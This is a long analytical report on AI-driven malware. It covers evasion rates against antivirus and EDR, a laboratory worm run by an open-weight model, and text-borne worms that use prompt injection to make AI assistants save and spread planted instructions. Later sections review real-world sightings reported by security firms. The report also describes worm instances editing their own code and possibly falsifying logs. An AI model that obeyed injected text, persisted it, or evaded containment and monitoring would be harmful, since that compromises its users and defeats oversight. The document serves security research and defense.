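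Attack methods trained on one detector often fail against others. AMG, a tool also cited by Košťál and Jureček, got 54% of files past EMBER but an average of only 2% past commercial engines. MalwareTotal's developers, by contrast, reported evasion rates of 93% and 99% against two commercial products. When Košťál and Jureček ran MalwareTotal against research classifiers, the files it produced did not consistently get past the leading products. The developers' higher rates may have come from using feedback from the commercial products themselves.

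### Retraining the detector

Retraining works well against changes that the detector has already seen. In the most thorough test, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (*REPLICANT*, 2026) attacked seven research detectors for Android apps. These detectors judge an app by features such as the permissions it requests, without running it. The attacking program used reinforcement learning to learn which pieces of harmless apps to add to a malicious one. Because it removed nothing, McFadden and colleagues treat the altered apps as still working.

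The attacker could try each app on the detector up to 20 times and saw only a verdict of harmless or malicious. On average, 78.8% of the apps got through, although the detectors had recognised all of them at first. When the attacker had practised on a detector of the same design, 96.6% got through, after fewer than four tries per app. Adding pieces at random got 59.4% through, so much of the success came from the detectors' fragility rather than from what the attacker had learned.

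McFadden and colleagues then put the detectors through 15 rounds of attack and retraining, this time giving the attacker full access to the detector. The attack success rate fell to 9.9% for the attacker used in the retraining and 16.3% for a different one. But the retraining also lowered the detectors' score in the first month of use from 80.4 to 74.8, on a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms.

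In another trial, the researchers retrained the detectors using only half of the available changes. The attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time with the full set. The detectors had become robust only to the changes they were trained on. This is a problem for defence against self-directed malware, because a language model can write code that no detector has been trained on.

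The outcome also depends on whether the attacker can retrain its malware generator, and whether retraining improves it. In the tests for *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), a detector retrained five times recognised every altered sample. The researchers then retrained the generator, and one detector's detection rate fell from 100% to 0.29%. When they retrained an older generator, the same detector still recognised every sample from that generator.

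Vendors have to keep retraining anyway because ordinary malware changes. The Android detectors misclassified 63.8% of the malware from 2022 before McFadden and colleagues altered any of it. Monthly updates with new, unaltered samples improved ordinary detection but gradually undid the earlier hardening. Attack success averaged 19.4% over three years, compared with 0.1% for hardened detectors that received no updates. Including altered samples in the monthly updates kept attack success to 0.6%. The attacker in that trial learned nothing new during the three years, so 0.6% is probably optimistic.

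Retraining can help the attacker if the new samples have the wrong labels. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware labelled as harmless to a classifier's training data. When these samples made up 0.5% of the data, the share of altered files that evaded the classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A vendor that automatically retrains its classifier on incoming files therefore needs labels from a source that the attacker can't influence.

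### Products that also watch behaviour

In *Mutate to Bypass*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial security products, some of which monitor behaviour closely. Their system used several AI agents to combine published evasion techniques, test the result on a machine running the product and revise it after an alarm. The system made 30 attempts with each of three well-known attack programs against each product, 630 in all. An attempt succeeded if the attack program finished running without being blocked or setting off a serious alarm, so a broken program counted as a failure.

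Yuan and colleagues left the successful samples on connected machines and tested them again a month later:

| Product | Attempts that evaded it | Still evading it after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender | 88% | 77% |
| Trend Micro AV | 86% | 73% |
| McAfee | 84% | 83% |
| Kaspersky EDR | 56% | 41% |
| Bitdefender EDR | 50% | 38% |
| Avira | 43% | 39% |
| Elastic Security | 20% | 19% |

These are the most worrying results for defenders because the products were running on real machines. With one of the attack programs, two older tools that fill in fixed templates got at most 30% of their samples past any product. These percentages imply that about 384 attempts succeeded at first and about 333 of those samples still worked a month later, so the vendors' cloud analysis had caught only 13% of them in that month.

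The differences between products matter as much as the high evasion rates. Elastic Security, which monitors running programs aggressively, blocked four in five attempts. Bitdefender let through 13.3% of attempts with one attack program and 76.7% with another, so a single evasion rate for a product is rather misleading. The products combine static and behavioural checks, so the totals do not show how often each type of check failed.

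Two smaller open-weight models, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), evaded Windows Defender in 80% and 83% of attempts but never got past Bitdefender or Elastic. They used a library of techniques that human experts had checked. Without it, their success rates against Windows Defender fell to 33% and 53%. For a worm that had to carry its own model, a small one might be enough on a weakly defended network, but the worm would have to carry such a library too.

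An earlier and more widely reported result was much lower. Citing Dark Reading, Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) reported that a specially trained model from the security company Outflank got past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time. When Yuan and colleagues retested that model, Dante-7B, only 14 of 300 attempts produced a program that compiled, and one of those 14 got past Windows Defender. This is 7% of the programs that compiled but only 0.3% of all attempts. The set-ups also differed, so the similarity between the 7% and Outflank's 8% may be a coincidence.

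Some trade reports claim more than the research behind them shows. Tech Jacks Solutions describes a demonstration of malware that defeats both signatures and behavioural detection by rewriting itself as it runs. It also says that nobody has independently verified the research, and it does not name the products the malware supposedly defeated.

### The cost of probing

Attackers in these experiments could fail without consequences. Unit 42's program had unlimited access to a detector's score. Yuan and colleagues watched for alarms on their own test machines, and assumed that the attacker had already broken into the target's computer but could prepare each new version elsewhere. A criminal could do something similar by buying the security product the target uses, but that copy would not include the target's own rules or the analysts who read its alarms.

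Testing malware can also expose it to antivirus vendors. VirusTotal forwards malware to the antivirus companies whose engines missed it. Yuan and colleagues found that samples they had uploaded there attracted new detections much faster than samples they had kept private. Security products on connected machines may also send suspicious files to the vendor's cloud for analysis. An attacker who needs many tries to find a version that works may give the vendor dozens of related samples in the process.

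Self-directed malware that rewrites itself on a victim's machine is in a worse position, because its first failed attempt could lead defenders to disconnect the machine. It might not detect the failure, since EDR can alert an analyst without blocking anything, which looks the same to the malware as success. None of these experiments included an analyst who was investigating alarms and could respond.

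Rewriting can also break the program, and a worm would face that risk in every generation. In the *LLMalMorph* trial, an expert spent nearly 14 hours repairing variants that would not compile. If a program rewrote itself every hour, as PROMPTFLUX was meant to, and each rewrite had a 75% chance of working, the rate for Exeinfector's less-detected variants, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of still working after 24 rewrites. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, and malware could test each version before replacing the old one, as Unit 42's program did. But it would have to run unfinished malware on a machine that a security product may be monitoring.

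## Laboratory tests: a worm that plans its own attacks

Rewriting may get malware past a scanner, but a worm also needs a way into the next machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that had no fixed way in, unlike WannaCry. Each instance examined a machine for weaknesses and devised an attack to exploit what it found. On a laboratory network without defences, the worm copied itself to most of the machines within a week.

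The experiment is good evidence that a worm run by a fairly small AI model can spread through many kinds of vulnerable machine. The researchers installed no antivirus or EDR on the machines, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a worm could evade them.

### Thirty-three vulnerable machines

The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers did not name or train further. The model fits in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models.

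Earlier evaluators had mostly judged models of this size too weak to spread malware. Guan and colleagues cite a risk assessment that placed even larger models, all 17 it tested, in its "green zone" for cyber attacks, because none completed an attack from start to finish against up-to-date defences. They argue that such tests gave the models too little support. In their own worm, a control program kept notes for the model, supplied technical information and moved on from attacks that kept failing. The two findings are compatible, though, because their worm faced no up-to-date defences.

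The test network consisted of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. Twenty were Linux servers and workstations, five were Linux machines that represented computers with a powerful GPU, four ran Windows, and four imitated small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some of these weaknesses were catalogued software flaws, including the one that WannaCry used. Others were mistakes that an administrator or programmer might make, such as leaving a default password unchanged.

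The researchers released one instance with no knowledge of the network and let the worm run for seven days without human help. They did this 15 times, with these average results:

| Stage reached | Machines per run | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a new copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

(The paper gives the second share as 73.8% of the network, but that is 23.1 divided by 31.3, not 33.) The longest chains of infection averaged about five generations, and two runs reached seven.

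Much of this may not have required intelligence, since a conventional worm with a long list of known attacks might have entered many of the same machines. The researchers did not run such a worm for comparison. The best evidence that intelligence mattered comes from mistakes particular to one machine, for which no ready-made attack exists. Instances identified 82.6% of these mistakes and 80.3% of the catalogued flaws. Once they had identified the weakness, they gained administrator access in 55% and 52% of cases, respectively. A worm with a fixed list would probably have done much worse on the machine-specific mistakes than on the catalogued flaws.

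Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, so the researchers supplied published information about the flaws that the worm could look up while it ran. Instances gained full control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. They succeeded in 15 of 17 attempts on a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, 13 of 23 on another called Copy Fail, and 13 of 27 on a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool.

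This shows that the worm can exploit a new flaw once someone else has found and described it, not that it can discover one. Human attackers also do this quickly, and were exploiting the Marimo flaw within ten hours of its disclosure. But a worm that is already spreading might start using a new flaw without anyone having to write and release a new version of it.

### Shared passwords and shared computing power

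The instances cooperated. Each reserved a machine before attacking it, so that two instances did not waste effort on the same target. They put the passwords they found in a shared store, and another instance could use them moments later on a different machine. For five of the 33 machines, the only planted way in was a password from elsewhere. New copies also received a list of the remaining targets.

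In one run, which the researchers left out of their results, they had accidentally packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm. Instances found the passwords, shared them with each other and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every instance but missed one, which still had the passwords and reinfected the network. Changing the passwords during the clean-up would probably have helped, because the surviving instance would have had to find another way in.

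The worm's design also lets instances share computing power. A camera cannot run the model, so an instance there sends its prompts to a machine with a suitable GPU and acts on the replies. If that machine is overloaded or offline, the instance sends them to another.

Switching off an AI provider would not stop the Toronto worm. Unlike PROMPTFLUX, which depended on Google's model, the worm uses a downloaded model that it can set up on the machines it captures. There is no provider account to close, and the worm's queries don't pass through a provider's safety filters. Defenders would have to find and disconnect the machines that run the model.

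However, the main runs did not test this part of the design. To run 15 experiments at once, the researchers ran the model on a pool of 30 GPUs outside the target network. All the worm's queries travelled back along the chain of infected machines to the first one, which forwarded them to the pool. Disconnecting that first machine would presumably have left every copy of the worm without a model.

In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the worm could set up the model on a captured machine. They supplied the administrator login, so the worm did not have to break in first. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), compared with 30 of 32 when it only had to start an ordinary copy. The seven-day results do not show a worm running entirely on captured computing power.

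Suitable GPUs may also be scarcer outside the laboratory. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them large enough to run the model. But most of the prices they quote are between $25,000 and $40,000 per GPU, and few ordinary offices are likely to have five such GPUs among 33 machines. A worm in a small firm might have to send its queries to a GPU elsewhere on the internet, and defenders could look for that traffic.

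The worm spread slowly compared with WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days. It took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. Infections also rose roughly linearly at first, although an outbreak should accelerate if every new copy joins the attack. This may be partly because the shared pool could handle only about ten queries at a time for each run, so extra instances had to wait. Guan and colleagues point out that faster chips and more efficient models would shorten these times.

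### Three tries at 44 per cent

According to Guan and colleagues, 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the instance had chosen a suitable attack but made an error carrying it out, such as a misplaced quotation mark. In another quarter, it looked for the right kind of flaw but could not find the faulty component.

A worm can make up for a modest success rate by trying again. If each attempt has a 44% chance of success and the attempts are independent, three attempts will all fail about 18% of the time (0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56), so at least one will succeed about 82% of the time.

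That figure is too optimistic for two reasons. First, the paper's own counts for the 33 machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, which is 34%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At 34%, three independent tries would succeed about 71% of the time. Second, the attempts were not independent, because some machines were far harder than others. The last column here shows what three tries would achieve at each machine's own rate:

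| Weakness on the machine | Successes | Success rate | At least one success in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web application that ran commands typed into it | 15 of 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Copy Fail | 13 of 23 | 57% | 92% |
| The flaw that WannaCry used | 8 of 30 | 27% | 61% |
| The flaw behind the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit agency | 1 of 54 | 2% | 5% |

With three tries at every machine, the worm would succeed on about 23 of the 33 at these per-machine success rates, compared with 27 if the rate were 44% on every machine. Extra tries help most on machines of medium difficulty. On the Equifax machine, the worm would need about 37 tries for an even chance of success.

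Attempts on the same machine can also affect one another. A later instance may have a better chance because it has a password that an earlier one lacked, or a worse chance because a clumsy attack crashed the service it needs. All the instances ran the same model and shared its weaknesses, so a new attempt may repeat an earlier misunderstanding, though it can correct a typing error. The model was particularly prone to misreading complicated websites, and it had trouble with the Windows command line.

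The calculation also leaves out the risk that a failed attempt will expose the worm. The worm made 659 failed attempts in the 15 runs, about 44 per run, and nobody on the network was looking for them. In a company with EDR and someone to read its alerts, any one of those attempts might have exposed the worm.

### A network without defenders

Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* quotes the researchers' warning of "a new cybersecurity threat the world is not prepared to face". The experiment supports the claim that the threat is new, but it cannot show how prepared the world is, because the researchers deliberately built a completely unprepared network.

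Every machine had a weakness that the worm could exploit, whereas on a real network it would have to search for vulnerable machines among well-maintained ones. The network was flat, so every machine could reach every other and no segmentation slowed the worm. There was no antivirus, EDR or active firewall. On at least two machines, the researchers gave the worm an ordinary user login and tested only whether it could gain administrator access from there. Guan and colleagues say they were studying the worm's ability to reason about individual weaknesses, not its ability to find rare targets or hide from defenders.

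The worm left consistent traces. Infected machines made regular connections through unusual network ports, new login keys appeared on them, and the same passwords turned up on one machine after another. Network monitoring could have detected all of this. Guan and colleagues say the worm left these traces because they chose not to build in concealment, and warn that a criminal could use the same reasoning to hide the worm.

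They may be right, since the AI agents in Yuan and colleagues' trial got attack programs past several commercial products. But those agents did not have to spread. The Toronto worm spread without having to hide, and nobody has published a test of a worm that both spreads and hides. Hiding would probably slow a worm down, because it would have to scan fewer machines, try fewer passwords and give up sooner on difficult targets.

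The worm did not disguise its own program either. Each copy could write new attack code for each target, but it relied on ready-made tools to copy itself because the model kept making mistakes without them. With those tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. Because the tools were ready-made, an antivirus vendor with a sample of them could have written a signature. The worm clearly broke only one of the assumptions behind the antivirus cycle, that a patch learned from one victim protects the next. The experiment did not test whether the rest of a worm's code can also vary from machine to machine and still work.

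### Limits that the worm could not reach

Instances of the worm sometimes changed their own code during the experiments. Guan and colleagues draw the general rule that whatever enforces a limit on such software must be somewhere the software cannot reach. A safety check inside the worm, or a firewall on a machine that the worm controls as administrator, does not meet this requirement.

Guan and colleagues followed this rule in their own containment. The main barriers ran on separate servers and on the hypervisor, the software that operates the virtual machines. The hypervisor blocked all network traffic except the kinds they had allowed, and even an instance with full control of a virtual machine had no access to those settings. No instance escaped, but the researchers accept that an unknown flaw in the hypervisor could let one out.

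They applied the same caution to their measurements. An instance that can edit its own code can also produce false logs, so they used a separate program to log into every machine and check for infection rather than accept the instance's own record.

The rule matters for antivirus because most products run on the machine they protect. Malware with administrator access to that machine may be able to disable the product or tamper with its records. Vendors build in protection against this, but a network filter or a log on separate equipment does not depend on that protection.

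### Worms made of text

The Toronto worm needs powerful GPUs because it brings its own model. A worm can do without them if its victims already use a model. Many people now use AI assistants that read messages, keep notes between sessions and run commands on the user's computer. A text-borne worm is a passage of ordinary language that gets one of these assistants to save it and pass it on to other assistants.

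This can work because the model receives its owner's instructions, web pages and messages from strangers in the same stream of text, and may follow an instruction that it should have treated only as information. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An earlier demonstration, Morris II, used it to spread text between email assistants but did not gain lasting control of them.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm designed to gain lasting control of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with more than 40,000 active installations. They counted an infection as successful only if the assistant saved the worm's text among its standing instructions, carried out a planted task after a restart, and repeated the text in a later conversation.

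Across 2,250 trials with five AI models, 63% met all three conditions. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Infection succeeded 82% of the time through an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, 55% through a direct message and 51% through a web page. No assistant later removed the text on its own. In a separate set of 90 trials, the text was still there after five restarts every time.

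The worm could try each assistant up to three times, and the attempts were not independent, as in Toronto. With the model GLM-5, the first attempt succeeded 48% of the time. Three independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 86% of the time, but the actual figure was 56%, because an assistant that refused once usually refused again. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less consistent, and its infection rate rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after up to three.

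The differences between models suggest that AI companies could do more against this kind of worm than against the Toronto one. They might train models to refuse such text more reliably, and a company that runs the model on its own servers could look for the text in what assistants send.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, showed that such text can also spread between different products. They tested three assistant frameworks, which they left unnamed because the makers were still working on fixes. Within each framework, and in a chain across frameworks, the text passed through three assistants without human help after the first message. It could also pass from an assistant with few powers to one that could run any command. Zha and Wang report 100% success with both AI models they tested but do not give the number of trials, so this figure deserves less weight than AgentWorm's.

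All these tests ran on the researchers' own systems. Zhang and colleagues ran every assistant on one computer and connected them through a simulated message channel, with no people reading the conversation. They expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly, because other messages would dilute the worm's text and someone might notice an odd request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) similarly distinguishes a controlled worm on an unmodified product from uncontrolled spread on the public internet, and the experiments are evidence only of the controlled worm.

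### What a scanner can match

A file scanner has little basis for flagging the infected file, because the file is meant to hold instructions in ordinary language and the worm's text can read like routine setup notes.

Zhang and colleagues saw this when they adapted their worm to Hermes Agent, a separate product that checks add-ons against more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked the original versions in every attempt. It did not flag reworded versions with the same purpose, and 34 of 60 trials (57%) ended in infection, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes was harder to infect partly because it reads an add-on in full only when a conversation calls for it.

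But rewording also limits how far the worm spreads. When assistants passed the text on in direct messages, each one rephrased it slightly, and the instructions gradually became vaguer and less commanding. These chains averaged 3.0 steps out of a possible five. Chains that used a web page averaged 4.1 steps, and those that used an add-on averaged 4.8, because every victim received the same original text.

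Those longer chains depended on a fixed web address or a particular add-on, which defenders could block once they knew about it. A text-borne worm therefore has to balance the risk of being recognised against the risk of breaking down, as self-rewriting malware does. Zha and Wang used AI models to search for wording that would survive summarising and paraphrasing. They report that this helped, but not by how much, so it is hard to judge how long this trade-off will constrain such worms.

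### Stopping the text from coming back

Zhang and colleagues gave the assistants warnings like those OpenClaw users share with one another, but these helped only somewhat. General advice to be cautious reduced the infection rate from 65% to 55%. The most specific warnings, which told the assistant never to change its own instruction files at a stranger's request, reduced it to 37%. Once the worm's text was in the same file as the warning, the model tended to treat both as equally authoritative and follow whichever was easier to act on.

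OpenClaw's built-in controls worked better because they do not depend on the model's judgement. One control restricts the commands that the assistant can run. Another runs its tools in a disposable environment and discards any changes to files at the end of the session. OpenClaw calls this a sandbox, although its purpose is to contain the assistant and not to observe it. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each stage of infection still succeeded:

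| Control | Text saved | Planted task carried out | Text passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Disposable environment | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the damage, but the assistants still carried the worm and could infect others with weaker settings. An operator who saw only that the harmful commands had stopped might wrongly conclude that the infection was over.

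The disposable environment stopped the spread completely, but hardly anyone seems to use it. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and none had it switched on. Only three files restricted commands, while 51 required a login. A login does not help against the worm, because the worm's text reaches an assistant that is already logged in. People who publish their configuration files may not be typical, so the share of all users who have the disposable environment switched on is uncertain.

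Frequent cleaning is a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues considered 40,000 assistants, each in contact with five others in every round of messages. They calculated that even if operators cleaned half of the infected assistants each round, between 37% and 58% would remain infected, depending on the model. With only one contact per round, cleaning at the same rate would end the outbreak. These figures assume that infection succeeds as often as it did in the laboratory, so they are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting an outbreak.

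Zha and Wang propose a defence that would let assistants keep more of their files. They observe that saved text becomes dangerous only when the assistant reads it back into the model and can still act on it. A text-borne worm therefore needs three events in order: someone else's text goes into a file, the model later reads that file, and the assistant does something risky, such as sending a message or running a command.

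The defence breaks this sequence from outside the model. The software that runs the assistant marks as suspect any text from an untrusted source, and any file that the assistant writes after reading such text. Once suspect text has been written to a file, the software stops the model from reading that file, though more text may still be written to it. A simple program may still open the file to check its format, provided that it returns only a short result and not the text itself.

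Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under this scheme. Their argument has two cases:

1. The text returns from a file. The file carries a mark, so the software refuses to load it while the assistant can still take risky actions.
2. The text arrives for the first time, for example in an email. No earlier write exists, so the rule cannot block it. The assistant may read and summarise the email, but the software withholds its power to take risky actions until a person or a separate check has approved them.

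The proof holds only if the software controls every relevant read and every risky action, the marks are never lost, and the model cannot remove them. This applies the principle from Toronto to assistants: a limit works only if the thing it limits cannot change it. The scheme goes by where text came from, so it does not need to recognise malicious wording, and the worm cannot evade it by rewording its text.

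In tests on one of the three frameworks, the defence blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They say that it did not disrupt ordinary work, but give no figures for delays or for harmless actions blocked. The defence could be tiresome in daily use, since an assistant that had just read an email from outside would need approval to answer it. Zhang and colleagues describe an OpenClaw user who loosened the security settings because approving commands was taking 20 to 30 minutes a day.

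## What security companies have found on real machines

Laboratory tests show what malware can do with an AI model's help. Security companies have better evidence of how often attackers use such malware, because their products send back records (telemetry) from the machines they protect. By November 2026 these companies had found several programs that queried an AI model while running, and attackers had used some of them against real victims. But Unit 42, Google, Cisco and Symantec had not reported seeing malware plan its own route from one victim's machine to the next.

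### Twelve samples out of 405

The most reassuring figures come from Unit 42's August 2026 study. Its researchers collected 405 files with different fingerprints from VirusTotal, published research and their own company's analysis service. They accepted any malware related to AI, even if it only used an AI company's name, so the collection ranged from ransomware that relied on a language model to cryptocurrency miners that had "ChatGPT" in the file name and used a victim's computer to earn digital money.

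The researchers searched for the 405 fingerprints in records from customers' machines that ran Cortex XDR, their company's EDR product, and found 12, or 3%. They also searched files that customers' firewalls and machines had sent in for analysis, and found about 15 to 20.

Most of the other files were demonstrations or tests. Some ransomware gave a payment address from which nobody could have collected the money, and some programs could attack only the computer they ran on or a private network. Companies testing their own defences had uploaded others, often submitting the same file several times during office hours. The remaining files were conventional malware with an AI product's name on it.

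The 12 files from customers' machines belonged to five families:

| Malware | Samples | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, a ransomware program | 8 | AI probably wrote part of the code |
| Recipe Lister, an app with a hidden backdoor | 1 | Posed as an AI application |
| Oyster, a backdoor in a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Attackers use AI to write this kind of delivery code |
| Rhadamanthys, a data-stealing program | 1 | Arrived at the end of an AI-assisted infection |
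| A file posing as part of 360 Total Security | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-themed bait |

(Unit 42's text counts seven FunkSec samples, but its list contains eight, which is the number needed to make 12.)

Cortex XDR raised alerts for all 12. Recipe Lister was by far the most common, with more than 9,600 alerts across over 50 organisations. It carried a valid digital signature from a company, so it at first passed static checks as legitimate software. The product then detected that this signer was rare among the customer's files and that the file's contents looked almost random, which usually means that a program is compressed or encrypted. The product blocked the file after a sandbox analysis confirmed that it was malicious.

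Unit 42 concluded that none of the samples required a new detection method. In its view, AI changes how people write malware but not what the malware does when it runs.

### Where the conclusion stops

That conclusion is fair for the 12 samples, but it is weak evidence about self-directed malware, because Unit 42 does not describe any of them as consulting a model while running, let alone planning an attack. AI may have helped to write FunkSec, but the finished program was ordinary ransomware.

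The records also end in June 2025, earlier than the study's date suggests. The endpoint records begin in December 2024 and the network records in June 2024. Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL only in June 2025, so the records end just as researchers were starting to find malware that queries a model. The study would count any file in the collection that attackers first used after that month among the 97% that never reached a customer.

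A more basic problem is that the researchers searched for exact fingerprints. If malware rewrote itself for every machine, each copy would have its own fingerprint, and the search would find only copies that someone had already collected. A worm that had infected a thousand machines this way might not appear in the results.

A vendor also cannot search for a sample that nobody has collected, and it has no endpoint records from machines without its product. Those machines may be easier targets. The search should still have found any listed sample that Cortex XDR had failed to flag, because EDR records many programs that set off no alarm.

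Twelve detections out of 12 is also a small sample for estimating a detection rate. A product that caught only 78% of such malware would still catch all 12 about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). This calculation treats the 12 cases as independent, but eight were versions of one program. If each of the five families counts as one case, the same calculation allows a true rate as low as 55%.

Finally, an alert may come after the malware has started. Unit 42 writes that its company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, but also raised an alert for every FunkSec variant that executed. Some copies therefore seem to have begun running before the product stopped them. A victim of ransomware may lose only a few files during a short delay, but a worm could use that time to copy itself elsewhere.

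### What the malware used a model for

The November 2025 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group covers programs that did query a model while running. Three of them show how different the uses were:

| Program | What it used a model for | Where the model was | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code to avoid antivirus | Google's Gemini service | Experimental |
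| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands to collect system information and documents | An open-weight model on Hugging Face | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching for more passwords and keys to steal | AI tools already on the victim's machine | Used in operations |

PROMPTFLUX came closest to a worm that rewrites itself. It requested new code from Gemini and tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. If both parts had worked, each infected machine could have passed on a version that no scanner had seen. But the rewriting function was inactive, and the malware's method of spreading never changed.

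PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator and ran its malicious code in the background while the user typed image descriptions. Google's researchers called it the first malware they had observed querying a language model in live operations. Later samples were better disguised, so APT28 evidently kept developing it.

QUIETVAULT first stole access keys for GitHub and for NPM, a service from which programmers download JavaScript code. It then used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for other secrets, and posted what it found in a public GitHub repository. Because it used the victim's tools, it didn't need its own model or an account with an AI company. The AI search worked only on machines with such tools, but programmers increasingly install them, and programmers' machines often hold valuable keys.

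In none of the three did the model decide what the malware was trying to achieve or how to enter another machine.

The same report lists PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that uses a model to write scripts for searching, stealing and encrypting files. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, researchers at the New York engineering school wrote it as a demonstration, and the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. Finding malware in a public collection is therefore weak evidence that anyone has used it in an attack, as Unit 42 also found.

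Two programs described in 2026 left more decisions to the model. PROMPTSPY, which Google Threat Intelligence Group examined in May, runs on Android phones. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of the screen, and Gemini returns the next tap or swipe for the malware to perform. ESET had earlier found it using this method to keep itself running. Google's researchers thought its developers had designed it for wider use, because the goal is separate from the fixed instructions and can be changed.

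The second is CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco's research group Talos found. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), it has four commercial AI models vote on whether it should next steal data, inject code into another program or make sure that it survives a restart. A fixed ranking of the models breaks ties.

Both programs are self-directed in a narrow sense, since a model chooses the next step. PROMPTSPY's model navigates a phone screen, and CLOSEDQUORUM's models can choose from only three options. A behavioural detector that covers all three can work without predicting which one the models will vote for. Talos never saw CLOSEDQUORUM complete an attack, because the copy it found had placeholders instead of access keys.

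### Cutting off the model

Defenders can disrupt malware that depends on someone else's model by cutting off its access to that model, an option they don't have with ordinary malware. If every copy uses the same account, the provider can disable them all by closing that account, including copies on machines that no security company has examined. A new signature, by contrast, protects only the machines that receive it.

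Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY, as it had with PROMPTFLUX. It also used what it learned from PROMPTFLUX to make Gemini more likely to refuse such requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That total covers every kind of cyber misuse, so it doesn't show how many accounts were used by running malware.

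Malware that queries an AI model also leaves traces. Talos looks for files that contain written instructions for a model, the addresses of AI services, or text meant to mislead an AI-based scanner. Its tool uses information about files that others have already analysed, so the researchers do not need to download or run the malware. On a network, defenders can look for machines that contact an AI service without an obvious reason. Such contact would be much more suspicious from a printer than from the laptop of a programmer who uses an AI assistant all day.

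Attackers have several ways to keep their malware working when an AI provider closes an account. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new Gemini keys without reinstalling it. CLOSEDQUORUM was meant to use four providers, so closing one account might leave three others working. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys; if so, the provider would have to disable a legitimate customer's key to stop it. QUIETVAULT's requests came from the victim's own tools and would have looked like the victim's work.

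Criminals also trade in stolen access to AI services. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes several cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response company, in which attackers broke into a firm's cloud account and used its AI services at its expense. The charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million. Underground shops resell such access for 10 cents to $25 per million tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage.

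In one of those cases, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about 24 hours before the stolen keys stopped working. Cutting off access can therefore stop an attack, but it may come late. It also wouldn't stop a worm that ran a downloaded model on captured machines, as the Toronto researchers intended theirs to do.

### Sightings since October 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, Google's researchers described attacks in which humans directed the AI. In September, Google had still not observed a fully autonomous attack outside the laboratory, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Two reports in the following weeks came closer to describing one.

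Symantec published the first of these findings on 21 October. Its researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy system that records attacks, and made it look like an unprotected AI service. An attacker's program tried to use the supposed AI model to decide its actions, and sent it a complete set of instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the instructions described about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The program was to find targets, break in, steal passwords, install cryptocurrency miners and reinfect machines it had lost.

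The agent was also meant to search for more exposed AI services and leaked keys, so that each theft could support the next. It doesn't need to carry a model if it can keep finding ones that others have left open to the internet.

The instructions show what the agent's creators wanted it to do, but not what it achieved. Symantec's honeypot did not run the tools. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* calls the nightmare scenario real, but notes that Symantec did not say how many victims the agent had compromised. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that total includes everyone who contacted it, so it doesn't measure this agent's spread.

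The second report, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 16 November, describes exploit_agent, a system that researchers found on an attacker's poorly secured server. The system used several AI models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch. It worked out from the difference which flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an attack on that flaw and launched it without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims, who seemed to include French media, entertainment and education websites.

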